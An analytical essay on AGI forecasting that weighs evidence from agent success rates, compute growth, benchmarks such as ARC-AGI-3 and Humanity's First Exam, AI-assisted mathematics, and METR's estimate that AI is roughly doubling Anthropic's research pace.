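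People who use the agents also value them despite the failures. Anthropic's staff reported a 4x coding uplift, and the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute for three months rather than lose the agents. An unreliable agent is useful when its work is easy to check, since a researcher can run several and keep the best result. If attempts were independent, a 46% success rate would rise to 71% with two tries and 84% with three. In practice, agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. Checking isn't always easy either, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

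As of July 2026, AI models had less of a cost advantage over people on open-ended research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Improving the record by 1% cost human contributors about $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and estimated that even the best were more cost-effective than people only on budgets up to $3,300. Stronger models have come out since.

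If the gap is growing, as Naam believes, the delay is not a fixed number of months. A 16-minute horizon must double 9.3 times to reach a working month, about 167 hours. The date when AI completes month-long tasks 80% of the time then depends on which trend continues from October 2026.

| Time for the real-work horizon to double | Trend it comes from | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
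| 3 months | METR's tasks since 2024 | Early 2029 |
| 5 months | OpenAI's 50% horizon | Late 2030 |
| 19 months | OpenAI's 80% horizon | Mid-2041 |

The last date is close to Erdil's median, but it depends on seven months of data from one company and on the least reliable column of the earlier table. A growing gap would also suggest that companies' training is improving models on checkable tasks faster than those skills carry over to other work. Forecasts based on benchmarks would then become less accurate each year. Naam thinks messy work will slow AI's improvement of itself for the same reason.

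### Compute after 2030

Erdil and Besiroglu also worry that the inputs will run out. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than chip sales for a while if companies devote a larger share of their chips to the largest runs. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, Besiroglu's three or four orders of magnitude, counted from 2025, would run out between 2030 and late 2031. At the slower pace of chip sales, they would last until between 2032 and 2035.

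Besiroglu based his limit on projections of energy supply and chip production. Part of the recent growth in AI chips has come from a one-off shift of production away from other chips. In 2025 Patel put AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5%, so manufacturers could expand AI chip output perhaps twentyfold by making fewer phone and computer chips. After that they need new factories, and the data centres need new power plants.

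Money is a similar constraint. Companies spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. The $10 trillion a year in Erdil's calculation is a hundred times as much, or about 9% of today's world output. Investors will pay for the next stage only if the last one earned enough.

Data may not scale in the same way. Erdil says that many human skills leave no good record to train on, and that better algorithms need real-world data as well as clever researchers. Besiroglu points out that companies could build reasoning models only after collecting tens of trillions of tokens of text, and nobody has a comparable dataset of everyday work in most jobs.

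If growth in compute slows around 2030, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year falls, even for a forecaster who is very unsure how much compute AGI needs. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks AGI needs up to four orders of magnitude more compute than is used today, and spreads the probability evenly across those orders of magnitude. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it covers 0.4 of an order of magnitude annually, so each year has a 10% chance of being the one in which AGI arrives. If growth drops to 26% a year after 2030, or tenfold a decade, that chance falls to 2.5% for each later year.

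| Chance that AGI has arrived | Growth stays at 2.5-fold | Growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 40% | End of 2030 | End of 2030 |
| 50% | End of 2031 | End of 2034 |
| 75% | Mid-2034 | End of 2044 |
| 90% | End of 2035 | End of 2050 |

The curve has a block of high probability in the first four years and a thin tail after it. A less artificial starting assumption would turn the block into a rounded hump. The slowdown makes the median three years later and the date by which AGI is 90% likely fifteen years later. If 2030 passes without AGI, the gap between the medians grows to nine years, with a median of 2042 for a forecaster who expects the slowdown and 2033 for one who doesn't.

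Forecasters with much earlier dates accept the same mechanism. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its own forecast has a long late tail partly because compute and human labour grow more slowly the further ahead it projects. These forecasters disagree with Erdil about how much AI can do before the slowdown, and about whether better software could make up for the missing chips. So far, the closest look at a real company favours the early dates. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

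## Whether reasoning, memory and planning are still missing

In early 2025 Hassabis named reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning as abilities that AI still lacked. Since then AI has helped prove the best-known conjecture in mathematics, and the top score on a test of learning in unfamiliar settings has risen from under 1% to 100%. How many of these abilities the results demonstrate depends on what counts as having one, since a system can do the same work as people without an ability that people use for it.

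*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard that covers reasoning, memory and planning. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of ability tests, and adapts human tests of those abilities for AI. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

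| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning improved the most between the two models, while memory storage did not improve at all. Planning has no row of its own because the framework treats it as part of on-the-spot reasoning. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so newer evidence on each ability has to come from other tests.

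### Reasoning and the mathematics of 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues define reasoning as solving new problems without relying only on patterns already learned. Developers train this ability in a separate stage, in which they give a language model that already predicts text many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as equations or small programs. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out a long series of steps. A program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the steps that led to right answers more likely. This strengthens habits such as rechecking a step or trying a second method, because they lead to more right answers. Language models without this training still did poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of elementary visual puzzles.

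The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest known test of this training. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier field. Stepanov's method uses a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied, and he warned that his own account of them "might make zero sense".

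The day after Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the volunteers and organisations behind the proof language Lean certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a wrong argument.

That September, OpenAI also announced that its agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, in a version where an outside force acts on the fluid. In November it released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model cannot simply have repeated the prevailing opinion.

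People who expect scaling to be enough can fairly say that few professionals reason about anything harder. Patel sees mostly persistent search and new combinations of known ideas, and little sign that AI is inventing new fields. The Riemann proof partly fits his description, since a mathematician chose the starting point and found the first substitute. But the ability to invent fields probably matters less for AGI than for mathematics, because LEAP's definition requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, and few accountants or lawyers at that level have invented a field.

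### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Models have been trained intensively on mathematics. In January 2026 *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on an annual contest in abstract puzzles, concluded that AI reasoning was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". On this view, models reasoned well only about what their training had covered. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the contest, released a test of this idea two months later.

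That test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI into a turn-based game without instructions or a stated goal. The AI has to explore, work out the rules, guess what it should achieve, and plan how to get there. The games use only basic concepts that everybody has, and people with no preparation solved all 135 of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which rewards efficiency as well as success:

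level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The score for a level cannot exceed 100%. An AI that needs 41% more actions than a person gets about 50%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking does not count as an action, so the score measures how much experience of a game the AI needs, not how much it computes.

ARC Prize reports results for two setups. In its standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes as it plays. In the other, the developer's software also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises old material when a session gets long.

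| Model | When | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and the models' reasoning in them. In one common failure, a model correctly saw what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the whole game worked.

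By September this had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model summarized each game in a few lines of its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in which order. When ARC Prize's partners let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, extended the solver to handle combat and moving guards, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

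The human players in that comparison came from a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for puzzle skill. The median player is also easier to beat than the second-best of ten first-time players, the standard The Decoder described at launch. Even so, ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from AI, and on these games it no longer does. The result counts against Sutskever's claim that models need far more examples than people do, at least for what a model learns within one session.

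However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is $139 per game if it covered all 135 games and more if it covered fewer. ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 per completed game, so the AI cost at least 7.7 times as much. LEAP's definition of AGI allows an AI to cost up to five times as much as a human.

Sceptics reasonably question how the scores rose. After Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that it was developed after the test's format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning's test predates the autumn models and can't show what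 data Anthropic used.

Skill at static puzzles evidently doesn't bring skill at exploring. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model that Thinking Machines released in November, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests exploration. So far, skill at exploring is found mainly in the largest developers' models.

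ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score does not amount to AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Questions that people find easy are also relevant to forecasts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 of them. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

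The exam's questions come in families of four closely related versions. Each family is based on a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts in May and June 2026, so models fail more often on the exam than on easy questions in general.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly at the first attempt. Each gave at least one right answer in every family of questions. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistently right answers across repeated attempts and all versions of a question, the five averaged 85.8%. The best models evidently have the abilities these questions need but don't use them every time, which is the inconsistency Hassabis complained about in February 2026.

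Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text, as one would expect, since more reasoning can't make up for misreading a picture. The 73% is a share of wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often models misread pictures. If the same mix of errors holds for the best models, visual mistakes affect about 2% of their first answers.

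An error rate like that matters little to a researcher who asks for five attempts and checks them, but it is a serious problem for an insurer that wants to process a million photographed claims without human review. Humanity's First Exam therefore gives some reason to expect AI to take over unsupervised work later than its best results suggest, but little reason to doubt that AI can reason.

### Memory and continual learning

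In the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, long-term memory requires a system to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. They look for three kinds of memory. The first is associative, which includes learning a user's corrections and applying them later without a reminder. The second is recalling the gist of a story or film, and the third is repeating a sequence exactly after a delay. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which rescored the same results, gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero on all three.

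How much a score of zero on one ability should count is debatable. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting all abilities equally, because a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to keep any new information from one session to the next. He doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. With equal weights, perfect storage would have raised GPT-5 only from 57 to 67 points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, so a single zero pulls the result down to almost nothing however high the other scores are. Both methods are defensible, but they give opposite answers about how far GPT-5 was from AGI.

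Developers have several ways of making up for the missing storage.

- A long context window holds everything that has happened in a session.
- Compaction replaces the older part of a long session with a summary.
- Notes and files hold what a model wrote down earlier, and a later session can read them.
- Retrieval searches a large store of documents or past sessions and puts the relevant passages into the context window.

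All of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so tomorrow's session starts with the same model as today's and differs only in the text it receives. Reynolds says that long context and retrieval "fake persistence", but Amodei thinks learning within the context window may be enough for most work.

ARC-AGI-3 results show unusually clearly what the workarounds achieve, because ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games with both kinds of memory and at six levels of reasoning effort.

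| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes alone, Astra mostly did better with more thinking, though the lowest thinking setting did worse than no thinking. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The loss of its earlier thoughts had mainly been holding it back on these games, and extra thinking made up for only part of that loss. On the games that both setups solved, preserving the reasoning also halved token use and cut the time to less than a third.

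The results support workarounds in general but count against notes, the kind that Patel compared to advice passed between saxophone students. Even a model that writes unusually precise notes lost over a third of the available score by relying on them. Better ways of using records may narrow that gap. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and her co-authors won the contest's best-paper prize for a method that gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code.

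One dispute concerns whether such help should count. In July OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3% by preserving its reasoning and turning on compaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted settings that every customer can use but rejected software written for the benchmark. That distinction was reasonable, because Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made set of strategies had scored 97.1% on a game the strategies' makers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

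Some systems do change their weights after their main training. *ARC Prize 2025* describes "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle and repeatedly uses feedback to improve it. In some of these loops, the system adjusts its neural network's weights instead of a written solution. Teams obtained competitive results on the ARC puzzles with networks that had only 7 million parameters and no pretraining. In the 2026 contest, the best entry solved 91.25% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Faisal credits the year's progress partly to adaptation during the test.

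These experiments prove that a network can learn something useful from very few examples, which is surprising given Patel's estimate of a millionfold gap in data efficiency. But a refinement loop works on one puzzle at a time, while an employee has to add skills for years, keep the old ones, and notice which lessons from one task apply to the next. The ARC-AGI-3 results have the same limit, since Astra's memory had to last only as long as a game. Neither kind of test would show whether an AI had become a better video editor after six months on the job.

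Developers have largely worked around AI's lack of memory when the work fits into one session or the project has good records. But AI is still only about as good as GPT-5 was at skills that people acquire slowly and cannot write down.

### Planning very long projects

No standard test isolates planning. ARC-AGI-3 requires it, along with exploration, modelling and choosing goals, but each of its games lasts hours at most. The planning that Hassabis and LeCun mean would require a system to pursue a goal over months, break it into parts, and revise the parts sensibly as things change.

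The best evidence comes from very large software projects. Redwood Research estimated that the models publicly available on 1 March 2026 could complete, with 50% reliability, some software tasks that take people between a month and several years. The tasks had to be easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the tasks the models could complete were far shorter.

In trials, Redwood spent an hour or two writing guidance for AI agents, then gave them two projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth. In some respects, one of the programs came close to or beat an existing commercial product, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The code was low quality.

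The agents' method matters more than the amount of work they did. An agent first writes a large set of tests, then changes the program, runs the tests, fixes whatever fails, and repeats this until its budget runs out. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. The tests keep the rate of recovery high, which limits the compounding of errors that LeCun describes.

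Redwood saw little sign of good planning. The agents did work in a poor order and tended to consider themselves finished before attempting any serious improvements. Redwood had to remind them what to prioritise and to tidy the code, although its instructions already covered this. It thought 15 minutes of human advice a day would help a great deal, because the agents made mistakes that were obvious to somebody who barely knew the project.

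In a harder trial, without most of what the method relies on, Redwood asked the agents to improve an AI system that experts had already optimised. They made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They mostly tinkered, and had trouble finding good ideas, choosing which to pursue and dividing their time among them. All three weaknesses concern planning. Building a program against thousands of tests hides them, because the tests largely determine what to work on next.

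Both sides can cite these results. Someone who expects AGI soon can point out that once an AI reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes, a project's length is no longer much of an obstacle. Redwood thinks this has already happened for easily checked software. Someone who expects AGI later can answer that the AI is succeeding through persistence rather than planning, and that this works only where mistakes do little harm and the task can be retried, unlike a company's decision about where to open a factory.

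According to Redwood, judgment is also improving more slowly than other skills. Redwood suspects that good judgment comes from either pretraining or practice in the particular field, and doesn't transfer well between fields. If so, agents will plan well in areas where developers can build many realistic exercises, and will improve elsewhere only as fast as pretraining does. Redwood guesses that pretraining progress is two to three times slower than AI progress as a whole, though it expected pretraining to speed up during 2026.

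### Robots and the physical world

LeCun's objection to language models is strongest where a machine has to see, move and handle objects. The evidence from late 2026 mostly supports him, although much of it is indirect.

Humanity's First Exam tests only still pictures and single answers, yet vision is still the main source of mistakes. METR's time horizons are far shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 four points out of ten for visual processing. They deliberately left movement and touch out of their definition of AGI, so an AI could score 100 without being able to pick up a cup.

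Driverless taxis show that machines can master a demanding physical skill, but they are weak evidence against LeCun's point that machines need much more practice than a learner driver. Even if Erdil is right that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, that chore, which most teenagers can do, will have taken longer to automate than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra built a working model of each game, used it to predict what its actions would do, and planned with it, which are the steps in LeCun's own design. But the games have none of the features that make him doubt language models. They pause between turns, the same action always has the same effect, and a few lines of shorthand can capture everything that matters in them. Nobody can describe a kitchen that way, and a robot pouring coffee has to act before it has finished thinking.

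Training also works less well for robots, because a company can't give a thousand robots the same half-folded shirt the way it can give a thousand copies of a model the same coding problem. Simulated shirts would help only as far as they behave like real ones.

These weaknesses matter most in forecasts of the Metaculus milestone or of high-level machine intelligence, less in forecasts of LEAP's AGI, and least in forecasts of AI that only has to automate AI research.

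### Why success in mathematics may not spread

The mathematical results should move a forecast of AGI by less than their difficulty suggests, because mathematics suits current training methods in two ways. Developers can mark practice answers automatically, and a model working on a new problem can check its own steps. The second advantage seems to be the bigger one. Redwood compared tasks that an AI can easily check for itself, tasks that only its developers can check in training, and tasks that are hard for anybody to check. The gap between the first and second kinds was much larger than the gap between the second and third.

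Proofs are also unusual in that they only need to be correct. Alpöge released no written argument because the draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no person could check the proof, but Lean's small core program can confirm that it has no gaps, and different versions of that program can check one another. A contract, by contrast, has to be readable as well as correct before a lawyer can ask a client to sign it.

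Somebody also has to state the goal. Lean could verify that the proof established the theorem at the top of the file, but people had to read the theorem to check that it was the Riemann hypothesis. They could compare it with an exact statement from long ago. In most professional work, deciding what to aim for is a large part of the job, and the goal keeps changing as the client, the patient or the market changes.

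ARC Prize is more optimistic about transfer. According to Faisal, its team thinks the proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 results draw on the same skills of finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. ARC-AGI-3 goes beyond mathematics in one important way, since the player has to discover the goal. Still, each game has a definite goal, and the player finds out for certain when a level is complete.

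### How far to move a forecast

Reasoning is mostly no longer missing. Workarounds compensate for limited memory within a session or a well-documented project, but AI systems are still weak at acquiring skill over months. Workarounds also compensate for limited planning in software that is easy to check, but planning is still weak where the work depends on judgment, and physical skill is weaker still.

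The invented example from the discussion of missing breakthroughs gives a rough idea of how much these findings shorten the wait. In that example, each missing ability had a median wait of four years, and researchers could work on all of them at once. Someone who thought all three of Hassabis's abilities were missing would have a median wait of 9.1 years. Removing reasoning from the list reduces it to 7.1 years. If the same person also thinks workarounds for memory are as likely as not to be good enough, it falls to 5.6 years. Planning stays on the list because the evidence that AI does well without it comes almost entirely from software.

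How much the evidence should change people's views depends on what they believed before. Hassabis had accepted by February 2026 that models could handle short reasoning tasks, so the autumn's proofs should have changed his view less than that of someone who still thought AI could only repeat its training data. The improvement on ARC-AGI-3 should have changed more minds, because it bears on learning from little experience, which Patel and Sutskever both thought AI did badly. Training on similar games may explain some of the improvement, so a cautious reader might give it half as much weight.

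The milestone matters just as much. Redwood's evidence should move a forecast for the Automated Coder a long way, because so much coding is easy to check. It should move a forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher less, because the agents were bad at choosing what to investigate. It should move a forecast for LEAP's AGI even less, because that milestone requires judgment in every office profession. A milestone that includes physical work adds a fourth ability to the list. If that ability also has a median wait of four years, the 5.6 years in the example become 8.1.

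## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Suppose reaching AGI would take ten more years of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. If that pace continues from the end of 2026, AGI arrives at the end of 2036. If progress runs twice as fast and stays there, AGI arrives at the end of 2031, and if the pace starts at double and doubles again every year, it arrives in early 2029. Evidence on memory or planning might add a few years to the ten or remove a few, but doubling the pace of research halves whatever total is left. That is why the AI Futures Project changed its dates within five days of METR's report on Anthropic, which put the pace at about double.

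Many people call AI's contribution to its own progress "recursive self-improvement". Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR avoid the term in a July 2026 note because some people use it for any feedback from better models to faster research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. AI clearly helps with AI research already. The open questions are how much it helps and whether that help can grow fast enough to keep progress accelerating.

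### How the loop works

The AI Futures Model simulates a loop in which better software lets AI do more research, while ideas get harder to find. A simpler version needs only two numbers. Let each doubling of software efficiency multiply research output by 2^a and multiply the work that the next doubling requires by 2^b. A doubling takes as long as its work divided by the speed of research, so

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(b − a)

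(The AI Futures Project uses the letter b differently, for a ratio of this kind.) If a is larger than b, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. The table assumes that b = 1, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and that the first doubling takes six months.

| a | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
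| 1.0 | As long as the last | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long as the last | 3 years 3 months | 15 years |

With a = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. That is impossible, so some assumption must fail along the way. One candidate is the assumption that the time to go round the loop once can keep shrinking. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis from Forethought, shows that this kind of runaway growth is possible only if that time quickly approaches zero, but training runs and experiments take time however clever the researcher. If no doubling could take less than a month, the example would reach that limit after 13 doublings, when software was about 8,000 times as efficient, and efficiency would then double every month. That is still extremely fast, so the limit matters more to whether growth could be infinite than to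 the date of AGI.

A shortage of chips matters sooner, because it reduces *a* itself. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where research compute means the chips that run experiments. If doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and changes nothing else, *a* is 0.55. If it also halves the compute that each experiment needs, *a* rises to 1. It exceeds 1 only if the AI researchers also become better at their work.

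The first of those figures may be generous. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a follow-up to his main argument against an intelligence explosion, reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel. It finds that extra agents solve problems faster but do much less to help solve harder ones. A lack of training data could also slow the loop. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can most easily make its own training data where a computer can check the answers.

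Even if a is below b, the loop can speed up progress a lot while the supply of chips grows. Each software doubling makes the next one harder by b doublings of work. AI supplies a of those doublings, so chips have to supply only b − a instead of all of b. In the long run, the same growth in chips therefore supports b ÷ (b − a) times as many software doublings as it would without AI's help, or about 3.3 times as many if a = 0.7 and b = 1. Someone who is sure that runaway growth won't happen could still expect AGI much sooner than past progress suggests.

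### Programmers with and without AI

The best-controlled evidence on whether AI speeds up any part of its own development comes from METR's trials with programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

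The tools have improved a lot since, and METR's later trial gave speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers underestimates. The data in METR (2026), reported in February, predate most of this year's models, and METR will probably find it increasingly hard to recruit people willing to work without AI. Randomisation avoids the common error of crediting AI with the speed of the people who choose to use it. But a trial of single tasks can't show how much faster a company's research goes, since a programmer who finishes early may wait longer for an experiment to run.

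Estimates from staff are much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees put the speed-up from the newest model at up to 12x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up is not the company's. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed by a factor of about 1.5, which is a reason to treat such estimates with caution.

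Records of code are harder to exaggerate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) argued in a METR note that this implies researchers' total output has more than doubled. In a simple case where coding is a third of research and researchers still spend a third of their time on it, eight times as much code multiplies their output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI often writes longer code than people would. METR also reported in its *Notes* that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's automated tests.

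Greenblatt's formula turns a gain in labour into a gain in software progress.

| AI multiplies research labour by | Software progress, research compute unchanged |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.11x |
| 2 | 1.46x |
| 4 | 2.1x |
| 12 | 3.9x |

Even if every Anthropic researcher worked 12 times faster, software progress would be less than four times as fast unless the company also ran more experiments.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

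METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, headcount and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

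The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The result depends a good deal on which models METR counts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4x. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's own estimate in the documentation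 for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7x, and METR's result is higher because it added newer models that the public has not seen. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. At a pace of 1.9x, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would produce a pace of about 1.7x, which is the AI Futures Project's figure. On Greenblatt's formula, AI must multiply research labour by 2.7 to produce that pace if all progress comes from software, or by about 5 if half of it comes from bigger training runs that AI does not affect. Both multipliers are higher than any the trials have found, but within the range that Anthropic's staff report.

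METR reached the 80% partly because it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out one other cause. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, and staff said that AI mostly assists people and seldom does research on its own. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

A similar acceleration has happened before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison, it found that three of four measures had sped up with reasoning models. The exception was a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no tools. Epoch AI says one possible reason is that recent training has not focused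 on such tasks. A benchmark index can therefore speed up because companies have found a new way to train for what it measures. METR acknowledged that its own index, which consists of easily checked tasks, may overstate real improvement, and that the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders cannot check the most important step. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group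 says*. That reason is credible, but it means readers have to take the 80% figure on trust, although they can examine the 1.9x figure.

METR disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. It based this on what it expects from future models, so the announcement is a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements.

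### OpenAI's loss record and Google's steady index

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November, in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

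METR (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

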